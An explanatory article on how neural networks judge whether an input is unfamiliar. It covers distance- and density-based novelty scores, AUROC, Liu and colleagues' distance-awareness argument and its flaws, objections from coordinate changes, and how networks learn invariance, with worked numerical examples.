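# Distance Awareness and Learned Invariance in Neural Representations

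## How a network's features are used to judge whether an input is new

A neural network that sorts images into classes assigns a class to every image it receives, including images unlike anything in its training data. Engineers therefore want the network to also produce a number that rises when the input is unfamiliar. One family of methods bases this number on distance, on the principle that a model should be less certain the further an input lies from the training data. A model whose uncertainty behaves this way has distance awareness. Networks also learn invariance, which means they treat inputs alike when they differ only in lighting, position, wording or other ways that do not matter to the task. Both properties depend on how the network represents its input internally.

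A classifier can be confident and wrong about an input unlike anything in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs, which labels an aeroplane "dog" with a probability of 98 per cent. This can happen if the picture contains the features that separate dogs from cats, even though the aeroplane looks like neither animal. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) traces such errors to the closed-set assumption, the premise that no classes exist beyond those in the training set.

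The error results from the network's normal computation. A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written h, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), called the features or the representation. In the Wide ResNet, a common image network, this list has 640 entries. The output layer then computes one score per class from the features, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" give 98 per cent and 2 per cent. Because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering the probability of "cat" raises that of "dog" by the same amount, and no probability is left for "neither".

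### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of shift

Even a probability of 50 per cent would not have shown that the aeroplane was unfamiliar, because a network can be uncertain for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data do not remove. A handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has been trained on. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs slightly, and taking more readings does not make the ruler more precise.

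Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more relevant data. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat will fail on many cats, and training it on more cats will fix this. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a working test, which is that epistemic uncertainty at a point is high if the model has never seen that point and falls once the model has trained on it. A classifier should have this kind of uncertainty about the aeroplane, and a novelty score is an attempt to measure it.

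An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data; all others are in-distribution. Distributions can differ in two ways that have opposite consequences for a classifier. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates them by dividing the attributes of an image into two sets. Semantic attributes fix the category label, while covariate attributes can vary freely without changing it. A semantic shift is a change in the first set, such as a class absent from training: the aeroplane, or a fox. A covariate shift is a change in the second, which alters how the input looks or reads and leaves its label as it was. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, cite a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.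 The images have changed, but the relation between image and label has not. (Usage varies: Valdenegro-Toro treats "feature shift" and "covariate shift" as synonyms and counts new classes under them.)

A classifier cannot be right under a semantic shift, because the correct label is not one of its options, but a good classifier should still find the correct answer under a covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most research on OOD detection therefore tries to flag new classes and ignore changes in appearance. They also describe exceptions, such as a hospital that wants its scan-reading system to refuse any scan that departs from the training data, even if the diagnosis would be the same, or a game-playing program that may be unfit for any environment except the one it learned in. Their broader definition of an OOD input is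 one to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. Whether a night-time version of a familiar photograph counts as new can therefore depend on what the user needs the model to do.

### From features to a score

Measuring distance requires a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance must be zero when the points are identical and positive otherwise, it must be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point must never be shorter than the direct route. The most familiar metric is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. For the points (1, 2) and (4, 6), the differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is 5.

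Most authors in this field measure distance between features rather than between raw inputs, such as the pixels of two images. Among them are van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), who consider distance in input space less meaningful for data such as images in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. The general method is to train a network, run the training data through it and keep a summary of the resulting features. A new input x is then judged by computing its features, h(x), and measuring how badly they fit the summary. Many versions work on a finished network without retraining it, which, as *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes, leaves its accuracy on familiar inputs unchanged.

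The simplest summary is one centre per class, the average of the features of that class. Writing m(c) for the centre of class c, the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

s(x) = the smallest value of ‖h(x) − m(c)‖ over all classes c.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, build a classifier around this idea. They pass the distance through an exponential function, so that an input exactly on a centre gets the value 1 and a remote input a value near 0. Unlike softmax, the method allows for an input that fits no class: the aeroplane can be far from "cat" and far from "dog" at once.

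Plain Euclidean distance treats all directions in feature space alike, although features may spread widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Its square is

(h(x) − m(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − m(c)),

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the training features vary around their centres. Take a class whose features have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between the two. A point 2 units from the centre along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is quite ordinary. A point 2 units away along the second axis has a distance of 4 and is very unusual. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) describes the standard version: fit a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, taken from the last layer before the output, and score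 an input by its smallest distance to a class mean. Other methods drop the centres and measure the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

Mukhoti and colleagues use a density score instead. They also fit one Gaussian per class, but they add the Gaussians, weighted by class, into a single estimate of how densely the training features lie around any point. They treat low density as high epistemic uncertainty. Density and distance are closely related, since for a single Gaussian the negative logarithm of the density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Both also pass the test for epistemic uncertainty given above, at least roughly, because adding a remote point to the training data lowers its distance and raises its density.

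A third way is to replace the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that assumes similar values at nearby points. A formula called the kernel determines how fast the similarity fades with distance. Before training, the model's variance, which measures its uncertainty, is the same everywhere, say 1. Each training example lowers the variance nearby, so it stays close to 1 far from all the data. With the common kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is distance in feature space, a single noise-free example leaves a variance of 1 − exp(−d²). That is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and more than 0.999 at a distance of 3.

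### Thresholds, decisions and AUROC

A system answers when an input's novelty score is below a threshold, and abstains or asks a person when the score is above it. Yang and colleagues give a low-stakes example, a food classifier that should reject a selfie instead of naming the nearest dish, and a high-stakes one, a car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. Detecting new inputs matters most when the argument that a system is safe holds only under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers define the conditions under which an autonomous system may operate, and how the safety guarantees no longer hold outside them. A traffic-sign detector built for Europe is outside those conditions when it meets a Chinese sign, and the system needs a way to detect this. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) write in *Uncertainty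 Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* that uncertainty estimates are valuable because they tell users when they can trust a prediction and when they need extra caution.

Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also flags more familiar ones, so a car with a low threshold returns control to the driver whenever the light changes. Raising it reduces these false alarms but lets the car act on more guesses. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, then measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one.

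Suppose three familiar photographs score 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones score 3, 5 and 6. Pairing each unfamiliar photograph with each familiar one gives nine pairs. The unfamiliar photograph scores higher in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 2.5 would catch all three unfamiliar photographs but raise one false alarm, while a threshold of 4.5 would raise no false alarms but miss one unfamiliar photograph. A score that ranks at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

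The figure applies only to the OOD inputs it was measured on. A score that separates cats from aeroplanes perfectly may do badly at separating cats from foxes. The figure also does not reflect how rare new inputs are. If one input in a thousand is new, and a threshold catches 90 per cent of new inputs while flagging 5 per cent of the rest, then a thousand inputs produce about fifty false alarms and, on average, about one correct alarm. Some authors therefore also set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that pass too.

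### What the features leave out

All the scores described above depend on the input only through its features, h(x), so two inputs with the same features get the same score, whatever the metric, density model or kernel. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, state the general rule, known as the data processing inequality, that a function of some data cannot contain more information about a question than the data themselves. The score is a function of the features, so it cannot contain more information than they do about whether an input is new. Li and colleagues conclude that no feature-based method can detect unfamiliar inputs well when their features are indistinguishable from those of familiar inputs. Strictly speaking, distance between features is not a metric on inputs, because two different images can have a feature distance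 of zero.

A small example from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates the loss. Each input consists of two measurements, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends almost entirely on whether the first is positive. The best classifier ignores the second measurement, so a feature extractor that keeps only the first loses no accuracy. The input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand units from anything in the training data, but its feature is 1, a common value, so a distance score computed from that feature falls in the normal range.

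Whether the model is wrong to ignore the second number depends on what that number measures. In a patient's record, an extremely abnormal value deserves attention even if it has never helped to predict the label. If the number is the temperature on a distant planet, the model should ignore it. The planet's temperature is nuisance variation, which is variation in the input that carries no information about the label or the right action. Achille and Soatto formally define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. Ignoring the medical value is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps inputs to the same or nearly the same features even though the inputs differ in ways that matter.

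The literature does not always distinguish useful invariance from feature collapse. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes ignoring task-irrelevant features as a strength of classifiers, but also calls it feature collapse and treats it as an obstacle to measuring uncertainty. The two overlap because the training labels don't show which irrelevant features would help identify a new kind of input, such as an aeroplane shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. No photograph in the training collection has wings in it, so wings carry no information about the label, and lighting may carry none either. Training on those labels alone therefore does not favour representing wings over representing lighting. A person knows that wings make the picture a different kind of thing and that dim light does not, but the labels don't contain this knowledge.

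A distance-based novelty score needs features that change when the input changes, but a good classifier ignores many of those changes. Can one set of features serve both purposes, and if not, which differences between inputs should it preserve?

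## Distance awareness and the argument for it

The main argument for tying a network's uncertainty to distance comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They treat uncertainty as a decision problem. A classifier must assign a probability to each of K classes for every input, including unfamiliar ones, and they ask which probabilities minimize the loss under the worst possible labels. The answer depends on how likely the input is to belong to the training domain, the region of inputs that the training data cover. They argue that estimating this likelihood requires a meaningful measure of distance.

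### The worst-case argument

Calibration error, a common way to grade a classifier's probabilities, compares confidence with accuracy. Of all the predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, for example, 80 per cent should be right. Liu and colleagues reject it as a training target because a useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated. If half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, a classifier can achieve this by giving both classes a probability of 50 per cent for every picture. Liu and colleagues instead use strictly proper scoring rules, which are loss functions whose expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. One example is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.

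The training data are evidence of how labels depend on inputs only inside the training domain, and Liu and colleagues do not assume that the same relation holds outside it. Any distribution of labels is possible there, including one that contradicts the classifier on every input. More training data would not help, since all of it comes from inside the domain. Liu and colleagues therefore propose to minimise the largest expected loss that any label distribution could cause. In game theory this is a minimax problem, a game between the model and "nature", which stands for whatever determines the labels.

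Outside the domain, the solution is to give every class the same probability, 1/K. Take the log score with two classes. A classifier that states 98 per cent for "dog" and 2 per cent for "cat" loses 0.02 if the label is "dog" and 3.9 if it is "cat", so its worst case is 3.9. Stating 50 per cent for each loses 0.69 either way. Any other split puts one class below 50 per cent, which makes the worst case larger than 0.69. Inside the domain, the classifier should keep the prediction it has learned. Liu and colleagues combine the two answers in one formula:

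p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x is in-domain) + (1/K) · P(x is not in-domain),

where p_in is the learned prediction. If the learned prediction for the aeroplane is 98 per cent "dog", and the probability that the picture is in-domain is 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55 per cent.

The proof assumes that the domain and the region outside it do not overlap, so each input lies wholly in one or the other and the weight is either 1 or 0, although the formula allows values in between. When membership is uncertain, the formula's prediction is too confident to be the best one in the worst case. Suppose an input is equally likely to be inside or outside the domain, and the learned prediction is 98 per cent "dog". The formula gives 74 per cent, and the expected loss is 0.83 if the label outside the domain is always "cat". An even split has a loss of only 0.69. If the probability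 of being in-domain is 0.9, the best prediction in the worst case is 88 per cent, but the formula gives 93. The best prediction still depends on that probability, and the argument needs only this dependence. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that they meant the result to show the dependence, not to supply a practical algorithm.

The premise that any label distribution is possible outside the domain is strong. It suits the aeroplane, for which no answer is right, but not a covariate shift such as a photograph of a dog at night, where a good classifier could still find the right label. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the longer journal version of the work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the uniform answer is conservative. A network trained on the class "truck" can reasonably favour that label for a pickup truck.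 The worst-case rule fits better where a confident error would have serious consequences. The paper's example is a cancer model given a type of cancer that requires completely different treatment from the type it predicts.

### From domain membership to distance

Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates, but their proof shows only that the probability of being in-domain matters, not that a model has to estimate it from a distance. A second classifier, trained to separate the training data from a broad collection of other data, could estimate this probability without computing any distance. Distance is a good substitute for this probability when inputs near the training data are more likely to be in-domain than inputs further away, which depends on the metric.

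Another argument for distance awareness does not assume worst-case labels. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) concerns networks that approximate a numerical function with polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. Suppose the true function and the approximation each change by at most L per unit of distance. If they agree at a training point, they can differ by at most 2Ld at a distance d from it. With L = 3, the error cannot exceed 3 at d = 0.5 or 6 at d = 1. This argument also depends on a metric under which the true answer changes slowly, because the bound is not useful where a very small step can change the answer completely.

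### Testing the definition

Liu and colleagues define distance awareness as follows. Let u(x) be a number that summarises the model's uncertainty at x, such as its variance. The model is distance aware if

u(x) = v(d(x)), where d(x) = the average of ‖x − x′‖² over the training inputs x′,

and v is a monotonic function, one that only ever rises or only ever falls. The bars stand for distance under a "suitable metric".

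For Euclidean distance, this average has a simple form. Write μ for the mean of the training inputs, and split x − x′ into (x − μ) + (μ − x′). After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because the training inputs deviate from their own mean by zero on average. What remains is

d(x) = ‖x − μ‖² + V,

where V is the average squared distance of the training inputs from their mean. V is the same for every x, so the definition takes account only of how far x lies from the mean of the data. It ignores whether there are any data near x.

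Suppose the training inputs form two tight clusters of equal size on a line, at −5 and +5. Their mean is 0 and V is 25. The midpoint, where there are no data, scores 25, while an input inside either cluster scores 50. If uncertainty rises with this score, the model must be more certain in the empty gap than at its training data. If uncertainty falls as the score rises, an input at 100, which scores 10,025, gets lower uncertainty than both the gap and the training data.

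In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues average the distance instead of its square. Every point from −5 to +5 then scores 5, so the wrong order becomes a tie. The order is wrong again for three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If each corner is 5 units from the centre, the empty centre scores 5 and each cluster scores about 5.8.

The table compares these definitions with two alternatives for the clusters at −5 and +5. The Gaussian process has the kernel exp(−d²/2) and one noise-free example in each cluster.

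| Position | Average squared distance (2020) | Average distance (2022) | Distance to nearest example | Gaussian-process variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the empty gap | 25 | 5 | 5 | almost 1 |
| 5, inside a cluster | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, far from all data | 10,025 | 100 | 95 | almost 1 |

The variance of the Gaussian process is low at the data and high both in the gap and far away, as a novelty score should be. No monotonic function turns the table's 25, 50 and 10,025 into variances of 1, 0 and 1, so the Gaussian process does not satisfy Liu and colleagues' definition, although they present one with this type of kernel as a classic model that does. Its variance also depends on more than the nearest example. Halfway between two examples, each one unit away, the variance is 0.35 because both contribute information. With only one example, it would be 0.63. The Gaussian process is useful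 because its variance is low where there are data nearby and approaches its maximum where there are none, which is a looser property than any of these formulas.

Later papers have kept the averaged definition. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) repeats it and offers a proof that its model satisfies it under certain conditions. *Density-Regression* (2024) relies on the claim that the density of the training features falls steadily as the average distance to them grows. This claim fails for the two clusters, because the gap and the clusters have the same average distance but very different densities. In the literature on spline networks, *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* and *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) use a better definition, which requires uncertainty to rise with distance from the training data under a stated distance function. They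 test this by moving away from the nearest knot. If the distance function is the distance to the nearest training example, the gap scores 5 and the clusters score 0. The flaw in Liu and colleagues' formula is therefore easy to repair, and their wider argument does not depend on the formula.

### Two conditions on the network

An ordinary classifier does not meet even the looser requirement. Its output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so its confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes are equally probable, no matter how far the input is from the nearest training example. Liu and colleagues consider distance from the boundary a suitable measure of uncertainty when all inputs come from the training distribution and the aim is to find ambiguous ones. Distance from the training data matters when inputs may come from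 a different distribution.

They propose two conditions that together make a network distance aware. The first is that the output layer should respond to distance between features, which a Gaussian process does. The second is that the feature extractor h should preserve the distances between inputs, at least roughly. They express this as the bi-Lipschitz condition:

L1 · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, x′)

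for every pair of inputs, with constants 0 < L1 < L2. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since two inputs a positive distance apart must have different features. The upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

With L1 = 0.5 and L2 = 2, inputs 10 units apart have features between 5 and 20 units apart. The ratio L2/L1, here 4, is the distortion of the map. The map is certain to preserve the order of two distances only when one is more than four times the other. For example, a pair of inputs 3 units apart may have features 6 units apart, while a pair 10 units apart has features only 5 units apart. A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor with a Gaussian process on top is therefore only approximately distance aware, and the approximation gets worse as the distortion grows.

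Liu and colleagues tested the two conditions on points in a plane, with 500 training points in each of two classes and a third cluster held out of training. A Gaussian process applied directly to the coordinates had low variance near the training points and high variance elsewhere. A 12-layer network with a Gaussian-process output but no constraint on its features did worse, with uncertainty that still largely followed the decision boundary. When they added the constraint, the uncertainty came close to that of the plain Gaussian process. The experiment supports the claim that the output layer is not enough by itself, but it does not test the choice of metric, because ordinary distance in the plane already suits this task.

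### Which distance the constraint preserves

For images and texts, the main difficulty is choosing the metric. Liu and colleagues' example of a "suitable metric" for language is similarity of meaning, which the 2022 paper explicitly contrasts with the number of words that differ. They do not mean distance between pixels or characters. However, their method for enforcing the bi-Lipschitz condition preserves Euclidean distance between inputs written as lists of numbers. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which take an input x and return x + r(x), where r is a small learned network. If r multiplies distances by at most α, with α below 1, the block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. To keep α small, Liu and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how much it can increase the Euclidean length of any vector. For image networks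 they had to set this limit well above 1, where the guarantee no longer applies.

The 2020 paper gives a reason to expect that the features will still preserve "a semantically meaningful distance": the upper bound keeps them from changing too much in response to meaningless pixel changes, and the lower bound makes them change in response to meaningful ones. But both bounds apply to every change, so the upper bound also limits the response to meaningful changes, and the lower bound also forces a response to meaningless ones.

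In a grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10. Turning a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels white also moves it √(100 × 1) = 10. The first change is a slight difference in exposure, while the second could remove a digit from a speed-limit sign. With L1 = 0.5 and L2 = 2, each change must move the features by between 5 and 20 units, and the condition does not require a larger movement for the missing digit.

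Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish surface distance, such as Euclidean distance between pixels, from semantic distance, and observe that the relation between the two varies across the input space. Noise changes many pixels without changing an image's content, whereas adding the single word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. They then state the proposition that if a network preserves surface distance, it also preserves semantic distance, with looser constants.

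The constants can become very loose. If ρ is the ratio of semantic to surface distance for a pair of inputs, the constants for semantic distance on that pair are L1/ρ and L2/ρ. For example, a paraphrase might have a surface distance of 10 and a semantic distance of 0.1, so ρ is 0.01, while adding "not" might have a surface distance of 1 and a semantic distance of 10, so ρ is 10. With L1 = 0.5 and L2 = 2, a single pair of constants that covers both cases must run from 0.05 to 200, which increases the distortion (the ratio of the upper constant to the lower) from 4 to 4,000.

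No constants satisfy both bounds for a perfect paraphrase. Its semantic distance from the original is 0, so an upper bound based on semantic distance requires identical features. Its surface distance is positive, so a lower bound based on surface distance requires different features. The proposition explicitly allows a semantic distance of 0, but it fails in that case. It can hold only if every surface difference changes the meaning by at least some minimum amount, which means that the inputs contain no pure nuisance variation.

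Liu and colleagues' own work on language suggests that a semantic distance can come from pre-training. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further to sort chatbot requests into 150 types and to detect requests of no known type. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for ordinary BERT. They applied spectral normalisation to only one layer near the output, and not to BERT's main layers, because they judged that pre-training had already taught the model to preserve distance. Most of the network that supplied the metric was therefore free of the constraint. The 2022 paper likewise describes pre-training and augmentation as ways to bring in outside knowledge about which differences matter, and spectral normalisation as a method that needs less computation but gives a looser guarantee.

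### The objection from changes of coordinates

An anomaly detector can use the data distribution instead of a metric, calling an input anomalous if it falls where data are rare. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that this does not remove the need for outside knowledge, even when the true distribution is known exactly. The numbers that describe an input are only one representation of an underlying object. The same photograph can be stored as a grid of pixels, a compressed file or an encrypted one, and no information is lost if the conversion is invertible. Whether the photograph is anomalous should not depend on the file format. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector's result should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

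Methods based on density violate this principle. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it falls where a change of coordinates spreads points out and rises where it pushes them together. If z = f(x), the density at z is the density at x divided by the factor by which f expands volume around x. For example, a standard Gaussian distribution is 90 times as dense at 0 as at 3. Replacing each x with the share of the distribution below it moves 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 0.9987, and makes the density exactly 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The objects are the same as before, but the one that was at 3 no longer has a lower density than the one that was at 0. Applying a similar construction to one coordinate after another makes almost any distribution uniform in any number of dimensions.

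Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can also make the order of densities match any chosen ranking of the points. Given a positive score s(x) and the original density p(x), stretching one coordinate at each point by the factor p(x)/s(x) divides the density there by that factor, which leaves s(x). Requiring the data to follow a fixed, well-known distribution in the new coordinates does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, a map can swap a chosen ordinary point with a chosen outlier while leaving the whole distribution unchanged. For uniformly distributed points, the map rotates a small disc centred on the midpoint between the two. The rotation is half a turn at their distance from the centre and decreases towards the edge.

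Density can also be a poor guide to anomalies in ordinary data formats. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 pixels in which scattered white pixels stand out against near-black ones. The near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white pixels are, so both have a density of about 0.001. One particular dark grey has a density of 0.0001. Judged by true density, the dark grey is therefore the anomaly, and white is no more unusual than black.

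In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) tested how a change of coordinates affects trained anomaly detectors. They are physicists who search particle-collision data for events that current theory does not predict. In their simulation, the background was a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and the signal was the same distribution shifted by one unit in each dimension. They trained an autoencoder, which flags inputs that it reconstructs badly after compressing them, and a normalising flow, which estimates density. Both detectors found the signal reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after an invertible change of coordinates that made the background uniform. Under another invertible change, both systematically rated the signal as less anomalous than the background. The researchers call these examples contrived, but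 they report smaller but still noticeable effects with realistic collider variables.

Distances, like densities, depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose the training data are measurements of a chemical's concentration, all close to 10, and two new readings are 1 and 20. In the original units, the reading of 1 is closer to the training data, at a distance of about 9, while the reading of 20 is at a distance of about 10. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the training data are near 1 and the new readings are at 0 and about 1.3. The reading of 20 is now much closer, at a distance of about 0.3 compared with 1. Chemists use both scales, and each can be computed exactly from the other. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same number of points, so it can produce any order of distances.

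Euclidean distance is more sensitive than density to a change of units. Converting one coordinate from metres to centimetres multiplies every density by the same factor, which preserves their order, but it also multiplies differences along that coordinate by a hundred, which can reverse the order of Euclidean distances. Mahalanobis distances stay the same because the covariance matrix changes with the units, though taking the logarithm of a coordinate can change them.

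### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the choice of coordinates reflects knowledge about the problem. A chemist who uses logarithms, for example, does so because tenfold changes matter for the question at hand. Le Lan and Dinh use far stranger maps in their proofs than an engineer would, and they concede that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector. But they answer that many formats result from choices made for unrelated purposes, such as the tuning of a camera's sensor or the way a dataset's makers shrank its images. If the coordinates do contain knowledge about what is anomalous, researchers who rely on it should state and defend it.

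They recommend one way to state it, which is to score an input by the ratio of its density under the ordinary data to its density under a background distribution representing everything else. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In Kasieczka and colleagues' simulation, a classifier trained to separate pure background from a mixture with 10 per cent signal, which in effect estimates such a ratio, performed equally well in all the coordinate systems. However, someone has to supply the second distribution, and for inputs unlike anything seen before, that means guessing what they will look like.

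A metric can be made independent of coordinates in a similar way. If ratios of concentrations matter, one can compute |log x − log x′| from the original readings or take the absolute difference between the logged readings, and the result is the same. Liu and colleagues' definition refers to a metric on the inputs themselves, and *Draining Fictitious Knots* allows distance to be measured along the surface on which the data lie instead of straight through the surrounding space. The objection applies to the practice of taking Euclidean distance between whatever numbers happen to encode the input, which is the distance that spectral normalisation preserves, but it does not refute either definition.

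One can also reject the principle itself. Le Lan and Dinh defend it by analogy with classification, where a perfect classifier can be adapted to any invertible change of format. But a classifier has labels that stay attached to the objects when the format changes, and a detector with only unlabelled data does not. Le Lan and Dinh also show that some invertible map swaps an ordinary point with an outlier and leaves the distribution unchanged. A detector that uses only the distribution and obeys the principle must therefore treat the two points alike. The same holds for every other pair, so it must flag everything or nothing. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detectors need explicit prior knowledge. A critic can conclude instead that it is unreasonable to demand invariance to every invertible map. Both views imply that the data alone do not determine what is anomalous.

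Two metrics need not match exactly to identify the same extreme outliers. Suppose one metric always gives between L1 and L2 times the distance that the other gives. If an input is more than L2/L1 times as far from its nearest training example as another input is under one metric, it is also farther under the other metric. The choice between such metrics therefore matters only for closer cases. No such bounds relate the number of changed words to the change in meaning, because a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A semantic metric therefore has to assign zero distance to some differences in wording, and the network has to learn which ones.

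## Invariance: what a network learns to ignore

A metric that assigns zero distance to a perfect paraphrase needs a network that gives both sentences the same features. This property is invariance. Take a set of transformations, such as rotations of an image by multiples of 45 degrees, and write gx for the input x after transformation g. The feature extractor h is exactly invariant to the set if

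h(gx) = h(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the set.

The feature distance between x and gx is then zero, however far apart the two inputs are. Trained networks are usually only approximately invariant, meaning h(gx) stays close to h(x). Closeness must be measured relative to the overall scale of the features, because shrinking them all would reduce every distance. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) measures how far the features of an input's transformed copies lie from their average, then divides by the typical distance between the features of different inputs. If the copies' features lie 0.5 from their average and those of different inputs lie 10 apart, the result is 0.05, and halving all the features doesn't change it.

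Invariance can also be local, holding only for small transformations or only around certain inputs. A network might ignore a tilt of 5 degrees but respond to one of 90.

If a network's features stay the same when an image is rotated, so does its prediction, because the output layer receives nothing else. But the prediction can also stay the same when the features change, as Kvinge and colleagues point out. Suppose the output layer uses only the first of two features, and the rotation changes them from (2, 1) to (2, 5). The prediction is the same, but the features have moved 4 units, and a distance score computed from them will change. A classifier that stays accurate on rotated images may therefore still have features that change with the rotation.

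### Invariance and equivariance

A feature extractor h is equivariant if transforming the input changes the features in a predictable way, so that h(gx) = g h(x), where the g on the right is a matching operation on the features. Invariance is the special case in which that operation leaves the features unchanged.

Suppose four features measure how strongly the edges in an image face up, right, down and left. A picture of an arrow gives (5, 1, 0, 0). A quarter turn clockwise shifts each value one place, giving (0, 5, 1, 0). The two lists are about 6.5 units apart, and no information is lost, since shifting the values back recovers the original. Keeping only the largest value gives 5 both times, so the result is invariant to the turn. But a picture of a square might give (5, 5, 5, 5), whose largest value is also 5, so this step removes both the orientation and the difference between an arrow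 and a square.

### Where invariance comes from

Some invariance comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the filter's responses, a property called equivariance. Pooling then replaces neighbouring responses with their maximum or average. For example, keeping the larger value of each pair in the responses (0, 7, 0, 0) gives (7, 0). Shifting the image one place to the left changes the responses to (7, 0, 0, 0), which still pool to (7, 0). Shifting it one place to the right instead gives (0, 0, 7, 0), which pools to (0, 7). One round of pooling therefore makes the output invariant only to some small shifts.

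Another source of invariance is augmentation, in which engineers train the network on altered copies that keep the original's label. This requires the predictions for the original and its copies to agree, but not their features. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks, trained on randomly rotated digits, with networks designed to be equivariant to rotation. All of them classified more than 98 per cent of the test digits correctly. During training, the ordinary networks' layers became hardly more equivariant, but their final features and predictions became more invariant. The researchers conclude that ordinary networks acquire their invariance mainly in the last layers, which most distance scores use.

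Augmentation also improves accuracy in ways that have little to do with invariance. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) built ten classes, each made of rotated versions of one photograph. Training on randomly cropped copies greatly improved accuracy on new rotations, although no rotation can produce a cropped image. They attribute part of such gains to the extra randomness that augmentation adds to training. They also compared networks trained with mirror-image augmentation to networks that are mirror-invariant by design. The augmented networks did better on small and medium training sets, and the invariant ones caught up as the data grew.

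Training on labels can produce invariance without either of these, because the loss does not reward representing features, such as the aeroplane's wings, that do not help separate the classes.

### The information-theoretic account

Achille and Soatto make this last point precise with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the features. The features are sufficient if they contain everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y). They are minimal if, among all sufficient features, they contain the least information about the input. For any nuisance N, which by definition is independent of the label, Achille and Soatto prove that sufficient features satisfy

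I(Z; N) ≤ I(Z; X) − I(X; Y).

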